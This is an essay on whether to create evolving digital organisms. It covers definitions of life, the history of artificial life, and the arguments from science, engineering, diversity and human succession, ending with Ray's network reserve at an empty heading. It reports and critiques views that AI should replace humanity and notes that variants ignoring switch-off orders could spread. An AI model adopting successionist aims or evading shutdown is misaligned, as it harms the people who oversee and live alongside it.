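# Whether humanity should create digital life, and whether a frontier is reason enough to try

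## What digital life is, and what creating it would mean

Digital life means computer programs that copy themselves, pass variations on to their copies and so evolve. Each one is called a digital organism. Researchers have bred such programs since the late 1980s, nearly always inside one machine or a closed network. Their field, artificial life, studies life by building lifelike systems from software, hardware or chemicals. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether anyone should build more capable digital organisms, what good or harm these might do, and what their makers would owe them. Some defenders of the work also argue that an unexplored possibility deserves exploring even when nobody can predict the result.

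The name leaves open whether the programs are literally alive. Whether they can evolve is an easier matter.

### Copying and evolving

For evolution by natural selection to occur, something has to make copies of itself, the copies have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and the differences have to affect how many copies each one leaves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom the writer Stephen Talbott quotes in a 2007 essay in The New Atlantis, called this process "substrate-neutral", meaning that it works in any material that permits these steps. Biologists measure evolutionary success by fitness, the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce.

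A toy program of five lines shows how far copying is from evolving.

```
1  wait 6 ticks
2  read this program's text into S
3  with probability p, replace one character of S at random
4  write S into a slot of memory and start it
5  go to line 1
```

Suppose lines 2 to 5 take one tick each, so a full cycle lasts ten ticks. Memory holds up to 1,000 programs, and the machine deletes one at random whenever it needs room. If p is zero, copies of a single program fill the memory in about ten cycles. A million cycles later, every program is still identical to the first, so the programs have replicated but not evolved.

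If p is now one in a hundred, some copies will contain changes. Most changes break the program, and broken copies leave no offspring. Eventually, though, "wait 6" becomes "wait 1" in one copy, which shortens its cycle to five ticks. Its offspring inherit the short wait, because line 2 reads the altered text, and they double twice in the time the others double once. If the machine doesn't happen to delete it early on, the faster variant grows from one program in a thousand to half the memory in about ten of the old cycles.

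A stranger change can turn the character that opens line 3 into the mark for a comment, which makes the machine skip that line. This variant saves a tick and never makes a broken copy, so it spreads too. Once it fills the memory, nothing there varies any more, and selection has ended evolution. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports the same outcome in a dozen populations of tiny language models (programs that generate text).

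The conditions exclude some things that look like digital organisms. A language model that copies its own parameter file replicates but, according to Hintze, cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. Engineers evolve bus timetables with genetic algorithms, which mutate candidates and keep the best over many rounds, but the timetables don't copy themselves.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a local newspaper, *The Press*. He proposed that machines were evolving much as animals had and might one day take humanity's place.

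In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. A machine that builds its own copy seems to need a description of itself, which must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions for building the offspring, then copies it into the offspring without interpreting it. Living cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways.

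Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematical biologist, got numbers to evolve on a real computer in 1953. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds those experiments. Barricelli used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose memory of about five kilobytes left room for a row of 512 cells. Each cell was empty or held a number. At each step, a number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers collided, they produced an altered number or destroyed each other, depending on the rules. A number that landed where another had just been could make a further copy. The experiments produced groups of numbers that replicated only together, parasites that needed a host group to replicate, and groups that repaired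 themselves after damage.

Barricelli concluded that copying and mutation were not enough to start evolution, and that symbiosis, the joining of separate replicators into one, was also needed. Even with symbiosis, worlds that ran on a single set of rules settled down and did not reach open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of organism.

Few people noticed the work. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, the historian George Dyson (2012) points out that von Neumann never publicised it, and suspects this was partly because he feared the public's reaction. People already found "electronic brains" alarming, and numerical creatures that might get loose would have alarmed them more. If this guess is right, the worry that digital life might escape is almost as old as the first attempts to create it.

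The field of artificial life got its name in September 1987, when the computer scientist Christopher Langton held a workshop at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Evolving programs such as Thomas Ray's Tierra followed within a few years. The subtitle of Langton's proceedings referred to the "synthesis and simulation" of living systems, and researchers have argued ever since over whether their work synthesizes life or simulates it.

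### Whether a program could be alive

Edward Trifonov found 123 definitions of life and reduced them to "self-reproduction with variations", as *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) recounts. Koh and Ling (2023) list 135 in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*. Hintze sorts definitions of life into five families, and how well software meets them varies greatly from one family to the next.

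| Family | What it requires | How software fares |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic (Schrödinger, 1944) | Maintains its own order by consuming free energy from its surroundings | Arguably meets it, since a running program needs a steady supply of power, though the hardware does the consuming |
| Metabolic (Gánti, 1971) | A metabolism, a membrane and an information template, coupled together | Has the template only |
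| Self-producing, or "autopoietic" (Maturana and Varela, 1980) | A network that produces its own components and its own boundary | Meets it in part: programs can write programs, but they do not build the boundary around themselves |
| Darwinian (Joyce, 1994; NASA's working definition) | "A self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution" | Meets it if one strikes out "chemical" |
| Cluster or graded | A family of features, none of them decisive | Meets it to some degree; there is no sharp test |

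Whether software can count as living under this definition depends largely on the word "chemical". Hintze removes it, arguing that it describes how life on Earth happens to work, whereas artificial life studies life as it could be. "Self-sustaining" is less of a problem than one might expect. A program depends on a machine it did not build, but a virus depends on a cell for its whole metabolism, and people depend on amino acids their bodies cannot make. Removing "chemical" is still a choice, since no experiment requires it. Keeping the word rules out living software, whatever the software does.

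For *What Lives?* (2025), published in the journal *Biological Theory* in 2026, Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked scholars from biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in three sentences or fewer, and analysed 68 answers. Sorting the answers by hand, they found self-organisation and other dynamics in 29 per cent, energy and thermodynamics in 26 per cent, and information or pattern in 25 per cent. Only 14 of the 68 featured replication, heredity or evolution, so the definition that best suits digital organisms is a minority view in this group. But only eight answers tied life to what it is made of, and 54 per cent treated being alive as a matter of degree.

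The team then had three language models score how closely each pair of definitions agreed, and grouped the answers into eight clusters. Two of these, one centred on self-maintaining, goal-directed systems and the other on systems that organise themselves by dissipating energy, held 66 per cent of the answers. The cluster for self-replicating information held three. The groupings are uncertain, because the three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54 per cent of pairs. The team also picked the respondents by hand and does not claim that they represent any field, so the percentages show a spread of opinion rather than a consensus.

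The answers vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote the study, wrote that life can exist in anything that supports computation, "including of course on a computer". The cell biologist František Baluška answered "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", which excludes software. The philosopher Anna Ciaunica held that people cannot make life at all. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguished living systems from units of evolution, which the Darwinian definition combines, since an individual can be one without being the other. Mules, for example, are plainly alive but almost always sterile.

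Some people think humanity has already created digital life. William Haseltine (2026), a former professor at Harvard Medical School, says in *A New Form Of Life*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. He defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy, and finds all four in data centres. He compares AI to a virus to answer the objection that it depends on hardware built by people. A virus genome made in a laboratory does nothing by itself, but when it is put into a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to copy it, and the copies mutate and compete.

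The reply answers the objection about dependence. The claim that today's AI systems reproduce is weaker. A virus genome carries the instructions that make the cell copy it, whereas engineers make exact copies of a typical AI model. New variants appear when a company trains a new model, and the company decides what to change. One could call this selection, as in dog breeding, except that dogs produce their own offspring. Hintze's experiments show that someone can build small language models whose offspring inherit mutations and reproduce in turn. That claim is narrower than Haseltine's and has much better evidence.

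The metabolic tradition gives another reason to hold back. In *Why organisms are more than machines*, the physicist Adam Frank takes up the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1966 argument that metabolism sets organisms apart from machines. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself out of new material or it stops existing, whereas an operator can halt a program for a year and restart it where it left off.

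### Simulation or the real thing

Langton hoped that computer models of living things would one day be good enough to count as "examples of life themselves" rather than models. On this view, which researchers call strong artificial life, life in an artificial medium would be real. Weak artificial life uses programs only to study living things. The standard objection to the strong view, from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is that a simulated organism is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot.

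The furnace comparison works for some features of life but not others. A simulated fire heats nothing, but a program that copies a file has really copied it, just as a program that adds two numbers has really added them. Programs can also inherit changes and leave more or fewer descendants, so software can really evolve. But it can only imitate metabolism, in the sense of turning food into body, just as it can only imitate fire. Whether software that evolves without a real metabolism is alive depends, again, on the definition of life.

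In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Eric Olson (1997) raised a different difficulty. If a programmer points at the screen and says that something there is alive, which object is it?

A digital organism might be a pattern of pure information, like the program one copyrights as opposed to any copy of it. But Olson argues that such a pattern never changes, while living things grow and die. The organism might instead be the electronic process going on in the machine. But then an elephant's metabolism should count as an organism too, and there would be two elephants wherever we thought there was one. The remaining possibility is that the organism is a piece of the hardware, a spidery thing of metal and silicon that comes alive when the program runs and leaves a "wiry corpse" when it stops. Olson finds this answer strange but the most defensible. The argument doesn't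 rule out programs evolving. It bears on how many organisms a computer would contain and where each one ends, which matters to anyone who wants to count them or treat them well.

Talbott's essay made a similar complaint about the scientists. Talbott argued that if someone wrote a digital organism's code on a blackboard and worked through its mutations by hand, nobody would conclude that the chalk was evolving. A running program also moves between memory banks, so it has no connected piece of matter that could be called its body. The physicist Christoph Adami, who helped develop much of the software in use, wrote back that Talbott's outlook was "hopelessly romantic", that science exists to make predictions, and that digital organisms are as real as computer viruses. In *Digital Evolution?*, Talbott (2008) replied that variation, inheritance and selection are an empty formula until someone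 specifies how things vary and what does the selecting, and that the programmer sets both in these experiments.

Adami has the stronger argument on whether the programs are real. The computer keeps copying them without anyone attending to it, using memory and electricity, whereas a person has to do all the copying on a blackboard. Talbott's second point is harder to dismiss. What evolves in a digital world depends on the rules its programmer chose, so results from one such world apply to animals, or to programs on an open network, only to the extent that the rules match.

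### Three decisions in one phrase

"Creating digital life" can refer to three different decisions, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The smallest form of creating digital life is making a replicator, meaning anything that brings about copies of itself. If a program copies itself exactly, every copy is the same program its author wrote. The author can read and test that program, so they know what the ten-thousandth copy will do, though not how many copies there will be.

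To let replicators evolve is to give up that knowledge. After enough generations the memory holds programs that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody understands.

Letting digital organisms run outside containment also means giving up the ability to shut them down. Containment means technical limits that keep the organisms inside a chosen machine or network. Hintze's programs, for instance, had no network access, could not start other processes and could write only to their own directories.

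Making programs that replicate, letting them evolve, and releasing them are separate decisions in practice. An ordinary computer worm spreads across open networks without evolving, while Tierra's programs evolved in containment. An argument for one decision therefore need not support the next. A biologist who wants to watch evolution under controlled conditions has a reason to make replicators and let them evolve, but also a reason not to release them, since release would ruin the controls. The fear that programs will overrun other people's computers is mainly about release, but the fear that they might suffer applies even if they are perfectly contained.

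They are not entirely separate. Evolving programs are harder to contain than fixed ones, because any variant that escapes gains room to multiply. And a program that copies itself exactly may start to vary if it escapes and other people edit it.

People can make these decisions without first defining life. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, but this did not delay the eradication of smallpox. The practical questions about digital organisms are whether they can spread, whether they would compete with people for computing power and energy, and whether they could have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for the organisms' own sake. People can agree on the answers to these questions while disagreeing about whether the organisms are alive.

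The word "life" does matter to anyone who believes that living things have value simply because they are alive. Such a person needs a definition of life. If the Darwinian definition drops its chemistry requirement, the five-line program counts as alive, which is a reason to doubt either the definition or the belief.

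## Arguments that digital life would be worth having

Most of the reasons people give for creating digital life don't require it to be literally alive. Scientists want to learn from it, and engineers want to use it. Some people think a world with more kinds of living things is better, and a few hope digital life will one day take humanity's place. Digital life confined to a sealed computer would be enough for the scientists, but not for people who want a successor to humanity.

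### A second example of life

At the second conference on artificial life, held in Santa Fe in February 1990, Christopher Langton gave four reasons for studying the subject. The journalist Kevin Kelly (1990) recorded them in *Perpetual Novelty*. First, Langton said, artificial life gives a picture of nature as a whole. Second, it will arrive anyway, as computer viruses already had, so people should understand it. Third, it offers a better way to make complex software, because evolution may produce programs that nobody can build. Fourth, it helps biologists, who have only one history of life to study and cannot, for practical and moral reasons, change one thing in it and run it again.

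Digital life would be worth having because it would help biologists, whereas the fact that it will arrive anyway is only a reason to study it. Every known organism uses DNA and proteins and shares a common ancestry. A feature found in all of them may be essential to life, or it may be an accident inherited from early ancestors, and its universality alone doesn't show which. Scientists call this the N = 1 problem because their sample of life has one member, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create 'Artificial Life' Evolve, Too?* A second example with a separate origin would help biologists distinguish the essential features from the accidental ones.

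The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin pointed out in *Artificial Life* (1990) that digital life would also let researchers experiment. They wrote that artificial life is to biology as physics is to astronomy. Physicists can change something and see what happens, while astronomers can only watch. Someone who studies a digital organism can read every instruction in it and can alter either the organism or the rules of its world.

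The philosopher Carol Cleland told Scientific American that organisms people build cannot supply the missing example of life unlike Earth's. An organism assembled in the laboratory from biological parts is still Earth's life, just as a car with some metal parts replaced by plastic is still the same kind of car. Makers of software organisms decide in advance which features of life matter and leave out the rest, with only Earth's life to guide them.

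Digital organisms can disprove claims about what evolution needs, although Cleland is right that they are not independent examples of life. If a programmer puts copying and mutation into a digital world, finding them there is not evidence about life on other planets. But anyone who believes that evolution requires chemistry or cells has to explain a program that evolves without them, even though somebody built it.

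Digital evolution can also show that a few causes are enough to produce a pattern. The computer scientist Danny Hillis bred populations of programs together with parasites that evolved to exploit them. Over a thousand generations, Kelly reports, fitness rose slowly, then sharply, levelled off and rose sharply again. Some palaeontologists see a similar pattern in fossils. Kelly's account suggests that selection and parasites can produce it without outside shocks, though not that parasites caused it in the fossil record.

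Biologists can also learn more from the one example they have, life on Earth. Chris Kempes of the Santa Fe Institute looks for patterns across species that follow from physics, such as how an organism's energy use depends on its mass. Such patterns should hold for life anywhere.

People deciding whether to create digital life can reasonably ask what it is for, and knowledge is a good answer. Takashi Ikegami, who studies artificial life at the University of Tokyo, rejects the demand for a benefit. He asks whether anyone wonders about the merit of their grandmother or their dog. But a grandmother already exists, so the comparison doesn't address whether to create something new.

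### Designs that nobody could write

Hillis also wanted to use evolution for engineering, so that people could state a problem without having to know how to solve it. His programs were sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons that put numbers in order. The parasites evolved to exploit the networks' weaknesses, which kept selection pressure on them. Hillis said he would rather fly in a plane running software evolved this way than in one running software he had written himself, because thousands of adversaries would already have searched the evolved software for faults.

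Evolved designs can have strengths that even their breeder overlooks. David Ackley, another speaker at Santa Fe, evolved simulated creatures and then rewrote their genes by hand to exploit resources the creatures had missed. The edited creatures scored higher than any earlier ones, but their populations stayed so small that Ackley doubted they would survive a longer run. The evolved genes had apparently suited the population as well as the individual, and his edits made them worse for the population.

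The method also has a weakness, because programs adapt only to the tests they face. David Jefferson of UCLA evolved simulated ants to get through a maze. The best ant in the first, random generation got two-thirds of the way, and after 100 generations a descendant had a perfect score. When Jefferson tried a new maze, the evolved ants never fully mastered it in the time he gave them, but a population that started from random ants reached a perfect score.

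Very little of this needs digital organisms. Jefferson's computer scored the ants and kept the best, much as a genetic algorithm does with bus timetables, so the ants did not have to copy themselves. Thomas Ray, the ecologist who created Tierra, expected people to breed digital organisms for data processing. But in *Living Together*, an essay from 1995, he proposed to "neuter" them before putting them to work. The user would have the evolved design, but the organisms would stop evolving because they could no longer replicate or mutate.

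A machine can be useful because it copies itself. Farmer and Belin describe a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and use it to build more of themselves. The study concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start. Ten doublings would turn that into about 100,000 tonnes. But a mining company would want each copy to match the original, since a machine that varied might stop mining. Engineers therefore seldom have a use for machines that both copy themselves and evolve in the open, though they have uses for each ability separately.

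### Whether more life makes a better world

Farmer and Belin wrote their paper for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked speakers how to preserve cultural and biological diversity. They replied that people could now create diversity as well. Many people value a rainforest above a plantation even when the plantation is more useful. If they value the rainforest's variety for its own sake, new kinds of life should add to what they value, whether made of cells or code.

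The amount of life alone cannot be what matters. If copies of the five-line program count as alive, a million computers running it would hold a billion living things. Few people would think they made the world better, or feel a loss if someone turned the computers off.

Variety is a more plausible thing to value, but not just any kind of variety, because random noise is more varied than any forest. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, similarly distrusts any formula that gives the highest value to a giant table of random numbers. The commenter would be delighted to see an improved forest somewhere, but would not replace every forest on Earth with it.

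Digital life may need experience to have value of its own. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) argues that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, so there was none before the universe contained anyone to see it. In a passage that Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) quotes, he also suggests that uploading a mind into a machine would be the same as suicide from the person's own point of view if the upload felt nothing. If Tegmark is right, a digital ecosystem as intricate as a rainforest but without feeling would have value only to those who looked at it or used it.

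In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last human on Earth destroying every plant and animal he could reach before he died. Most people feel that this would be wrong, even though no human would miss what he destroyed. Their reaction suggests that they value living things for more than human enjoyment. The feeling may not extend to software, though. It may come partly from the animals' own experiences and partly from the billions of years it took to produce them, whereas an operator can restore a digital world from a backup.

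If digital organisms could have good lives, their number would matter, which raises a problem. Suppose that eight billion people each have a welfare of 50 on some scale, for a total of 400 billion. A trillion digital minds with lives barely worth living, at a welfare of 1 each, would total one trillion. Someone who wanted only the largest total would have to replace the people with the programs. Derek Parfit, who made the general form of this problem famous in 1984, called it the repugnant conclusion.

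*Eigenism* (2026) proposes that a mind has moral weight partly because it brings something irreplaceable to a community, and that near-identical minds have to divide the credit for whatever they share. A trillion generic programs would then add very little, so creating them would not justify replacing humanity. But if two identical programs were in agony, dividing the credit would seem to make each one's pain count for less because the other existed, which is hard to believe.

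*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) leaves open whether the existence of artificial beings that can feel is good in itself. A safer claim is that their existence would be good if their lives went well. But a creator who can't tell whether a program is happy, suffering or feeling nothing can't yet use that claim as a reason to make more such programs.

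### A successor to humanity

The most ambitious hope is that digital life will succeed humans as the leading form of life. Farmer and Belin stated it early and with unusual care. Gell-Mann had asked where the speakers' work would lead in fifty to a hundred years, and Farmer and Belin answered that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within that time, which means between 2040 and 2090. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce, evolve into something else and be alive "under any reasonable definition of the word".

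The forecast rested partly on hardware. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, so by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as in 1990. Farmer and Belin put the human brain at ten billion neurons, each handling 100 bits a second, and expected computers to match it around 2030. Even if they had underestimated the brain a thousandfold, computers would match it only twenty years later. Software was harder to predict. A small change usually broke a computer program, whereas living things survive many mutations. If a few conceptual breakthroughs solved this problem, artificial life would fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century.

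Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to change how evolution works. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass the stretch on to its young. People do pass on what they learn, so human culture changes much faster than bodies do. Artificial organisms could pass on improvements to their own design in the same way. One that saw the use of a longer neck could rewrite the design of its offspring. Farmer and Belin compared this to the rise of culture, and saw both as part of a history they took from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought evolution was a general tendency of matter to organise itself, with Darwin's process as a special case.

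They also noted that no species has lasted forever, and saw no reason why humans should. They thought humans might be the first species to create its own successor, and that future minds might remember humanity mainly for that. They wrote that shunning artificial life "without deeper consideration" reflects a "shallow anthropocentrism", an unthinking habit of putting humans at the centre. But they had serious fears of their own about artificial life.

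Farmer and Belin feared weapons most. They expected armies to find many uses for artificial organisms, from battlefield robots to satellites, and warned that even if people agreed to dismantle self-reproducing war machines, they might no longer be able to. Their example was Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a planet's self-reproducing missile defences have evolved into a ring of hostile machines beyond its inhabitants' control. Farmer and Belin hoped treaties would suppress such weapons before anyone built them, but the history of nuclear arms made them doubtful.

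They drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec for their figures on computing power. His book *Mind Children* (1988) gave the best-known image of machines succeeding humans. Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's children, which would inherit its culture but not its genes and eventually outgrow their parents.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark attributes a similar view to Google co-founder Larry Page, recalling an argument Page had with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley in 2015. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" and that people should let digital minds loose and allow the best minds to win. He also called Musk a "speciesist", a label Musk later said he had accepted, as The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI digital god* reports. This is Tegmark's memory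 of a conversation, so it may not do justice to Page's reasons.

If a digital mind could suffer, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain just because it ran on silicon. The charge of speciesism therefore supports a duty to treat existing digital minds fairly, but it doesn't establish a duty to create new ones or to make way for them, which Page's argument requires.

Succession now has an organised following. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). Other optimists make more modest claims. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public speakers' arguments about AI and human survival, five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would solve threats to humanity, and four that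 AI would carry life from Earth into space. Only one presented AI as an extension of life's struggle against disorder, the argument closest to Page's.

### Whether AIs are our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to turn Moravec's image into a literal claim. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), he observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. It therefore matters a great deal whether AIs are our rivals or our descendants.

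Hanson uses "descendant" as a technical term in the general theory of selection. A thing has descendants if it tends to cause similar future things that share this tendency, and DNA is only one way to do that. A novelist has descendants if their book leads other people to write similar books. A pebble kicked into other pebbles also has descendants, until friction stops them. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. Hanson expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well, because they are inheriting as much of human culture as they can hold.

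One can accept the definition and still reject the conclusion. Readers replied under the post that people care about particular human beings, and about humanity for the traits they share with it. Extending the definition to cover AIs does not make anyone care about them. Hanson's own test also counts against replacement, because people alive today will have human descendants too, and have no reason to favour an AI descendant that would do those humans a great deal of harm by pushing them aside.

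Hanson also appeals to what evolution favours. In a 2023 passage quoted in a critical blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he wrote that fighting our descendants because they seem strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". By this standard, a hermit who leaves neither children nor followers has also made a mistake, but he has done nothing wrong. Natural selection can explain why people have certain instincts, but not which ones they should follow.

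Ancestry doesn't settle who counts as an heir. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) distinguishes between descending from something and being recognised as continuing it. When a company splits into five, all five descend from it, but someone still has to decide which one keeps the name.

### Why the next step need not be a good one

In *Living Together*, Ray answered colleagues who thought it natural and inevitable that artificial life would replace organic life. They pointed to two earlier takeovers. On one theory of life's origin, the first genes were clay crystals, and nucleic acids such as DNA replaced them. Later, the argument went, culture took over from genes in humans. Ray replied that neither case shows one form of life giving way to another. The arrival of nucleic acids, whatever came before them, was more the beginning of life than a replacement, and culture grew on top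 of genetic evolution, which still continues.

Ray trusted organic evolution more than human culture, which was destroying the rainforest that evolution had produced. But evolution also produced malaria, and it may produce other terrible things as well as beautiful ones.

The same problem undermines the argument that life has become more complex and intelligent, and that digital life would be good because it would continue the trend. This works only if whatever evolution produces next is an improvement, and often it isn't. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the guts their ancestors had. The five-line program can even evolve into one that never changes again.

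Farmer and Belin's point that no species lasts forever doesn't show that digital life would be worth having. Every person dies, and nobody thinks this is a reason to bring a death forward. Many species have also gone extinct without leaving descendants.

Supporters of succession can repair the argument by saying what would make the successors good. Farmer and Belin hoped for enlightened creatures wiser than humans, and the successionists in the Vox report believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. But then the case rests on wisdom and goodness, not evolution. Supporters would have to show that people can build these qualities into digital life and keep them there as it evolves. It would also be odd if morally superior beings had to displace anyone.

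Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea may spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which AI replacing humanity is heroic or inevitable eases the pain. This may explain some of the idea's appeal, but a comforting idea can still be true, so the arguments for it still need to be answered.

Ray preferred coexistence. He wrote that each evolving species pursues its own survival without regard for others, so we should treat freely evolving artificial organisms as potentially dangerous and confine them until we understand them well. He thought digital organisms probably could not evolve on ordinary computers, because their machine languages break too easily, but he noted that nobody had tested this. Even confined organisms might have interests that conflict with ours, so he wanted to restrict the equipment they could control. Replicating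 robots or chemicals would share physical space with people, so he urged researchers to move to special facilities before self-replication became possible. He believed intelligent machines that don't replicate could still help life spread into space.

### Whether a digital society would last

Another argument for succession is survival. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, fears that humans with powerful technology will destroy themselves and the rest of the biosphere. In *Life revolution scenario* (2023), he and Matsuo propose that humanity hand control of technology to a society of digital life forms and retire voluntarily, as a parent would.

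They trace the danger to the way life on Earth reproduces. Organisms keep making near-copies of themselves, the copies compete for limited resources, and thrifty groups lose to greedy ones. With weapons that can wreck the whole biosphere, this competition could end in disaster. Digital life forms could avoid it by giving up this way of reproducing. Their society would design each individual for a task, start it when needed and then switch it off. This wouldn't kill the individual, because its saved state could run again later. Each would also check its aims against a shared goal.

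That goal is the "survival of information", which Yamakawa and Matsuo take to be the universal goal of life. They concede that their reasoning doesn't prove this and say they assume it because they see no better candidate. Even if all living things do preserve information, that doesn't show that preserving it is worthwhile. A society in which nobody felt anything could pursue the goal as well as a happy one.

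The plan also works only if the digital life forms don't evolve freely. If an error led one of them to make extra copies of itself and ignore the order to switch off, the copies would inherit both behaviors and take computing time from the individuals that obey. The variant with the shorter wait spreads in the same way in the five-line program, and Yamakawa and Matsuo themselves use this process to explain why thrifty organisms lose out on Earth. The society they propose would have to find and stop every such variant for as long as it lasted. Being digital would not be enough to achieve this, though shared goals and mutual monitoring might be.

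Yamakawa's later work is more cautious. After withdrawing the first paper from a journal, he reworked half of it as *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024). It begins by warning that a digital society might also destroy itself, and presents a well-designed one as a support for human society. In 2025, as he explains in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, he published a manifesto asking people to accept AI as a symbiotic partner. Even so, *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a transition from human-led to AI-led governance.

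His paper *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, energy supply and the manufacture of new hardware. He had several language models rate how hard each would be to achieve, and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century with 2024 technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. The ratings are only the models' opinions, so they are weak evidence about dates. The list is more useful because it shows how much digital life would still need from people. If it replaced people before it could make its own chips, it would fail when its hardware wore out.

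## The frontier argument

Most defenders of digital life name a benefit it would bring, such as knowledge, better software or an heir to humanity. Others see no need to name one. In *The Code is Alive*, Moynihan and Loewith introduce a 1992 article about Thomas Ray's evolving programs by noting that Ray did all of this in the 1990s. They write that people now have far more computing power, "so what are we waiting for?"

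Behind that question lies the frontier argument, the claim that an unexplored technological possibility is itself a reason to pursue it, even when its benefits and risks are unclear. Applied to digital life, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Digital life is a large field of possibilities that people have barely explored.
2. Nobody can find out what good or harm it holds without exploring it.
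3. People have good reason to explore such a field even when its benefits and risks are unclear.
4. Therefore, people have good reason to create digital life and let it evolve.

Few people dispute that digital life is mostly unexplored. The third premise causes most of the disagreement, and people support it in at least five ways:

- Exploring is good in itself, whatever it turns up.
- Past frontiers paid off in ways nobody foresaw, so this one probably will too.
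- Exploring is part of human nature.
- A society that stops exploring decays.
- Nobody can judge a frontier before entering it.

"Good reason" can also mean either a consideration in favor of doing something or enough justification to do it. A hiker who wonders what lies beyond a ridge has a reason to go and look, but a better reason to stay put if avalanches are likely. If the frontier argument offers only a reason that can be outweighed in this way, almost anyone can accept it, and it settles very little. To answer the objection that evolving programs might be dangerous, its defenders must show that the unexplored possibility justifies going ahead before anyone knows whether the objection is right.

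### Ray's reserve for digital organisms

Ray made the fullest case of this kind. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked people to donate spare processing time on thousands of computers so that digital organisms could evolve freely across the internet. He had studied tropical forests for twenty years, and he paired the plan with one to save rainforest in Costa Rica. In his summary, *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves*, the rainforest reserve would protect existing forms of life and the digital one would make room for new ones.

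Thomas Ray wanted a network because evolution in Tierra, his program for a single computer, kept favouring small organisms. A program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly could beat more elaborate ones, because longer programs took longer to copy and organisms gained nothing by doing more than copying themselves.

Ray thought a network would drive digital organisms to become more complex. His software would use only the processor time that a computer's owner did not need, so there would be plenty at night and little during the day. Organisms that could sense this and move would do better, perhaps by following the darkness around the planet. They would also have to avoid all crowding onto the same machine. Once they had become more complex, each would be part of the others' environment, and adapting to one another would increase their complexity further. Ray had seen this in rainforests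 that grow on white sand. The physical surroundings there are sand, air, water and sunlight, yet hundreds of thousands of species live there, mostly by adapting to other species. According to the California Academy of Sciences, he estimated that a single computer complex enough for the purpose would cost 300 million dollars.

Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals that began about 540 million years ago. By his account, life appeared 3.5 billion years ago, stayed single-celled until about 600 million years ago, and then changed abruptly into large animals with nervous systems. He thought complexity might have grown a hundred-millionfold in three million years.

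The suddenness mattered to him. He wrote that using evolution to produce complex software would probably be hopeless if complexity had built up steadily throughout the history of life. But if most of it arrived in a burst once conditions were right, people might only have to supply those conditions.

He also thought computers were a better medium for evolution than chemistry. He asked readers to imagine that they were robots with silicon brains who had never heard of carbon-based life. A robot brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, and asks whether anyone could build a computer out of it. The theoreticians say yes, but the engineers ask why anyone would bother when silicon is so much better. Ray agreed with the engineers that carbon is a poor material for processing information. Since evolution had produced the human mind from it anyway, he expected evolution to get further,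 and sooner, in machines designed to process information.

Both arguments have gaps. The Cambrian explosion happened once, on one planet, and biologists still disagree about whether oxygen, new genes, predators or some mixture of these caused it. Without knowing the cause, we can't be confident that a varied network would produce another. Ray allowed for this, writing only that digital evolution might be practical "if" such explosions are a general property of evolving systems. As for silicon, mutations break programs in ordinary machine languages so easily that Ray had to invent a virtual computer that tolerated mutations better before his programs could evolve.

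The burst has not happened. A retrospective and interview in Grow by Ginkgo (2021) reports that evolution in Tierra always levelled off after producing novelty early on, and that the networked version faltered.

### What the reserve would produce

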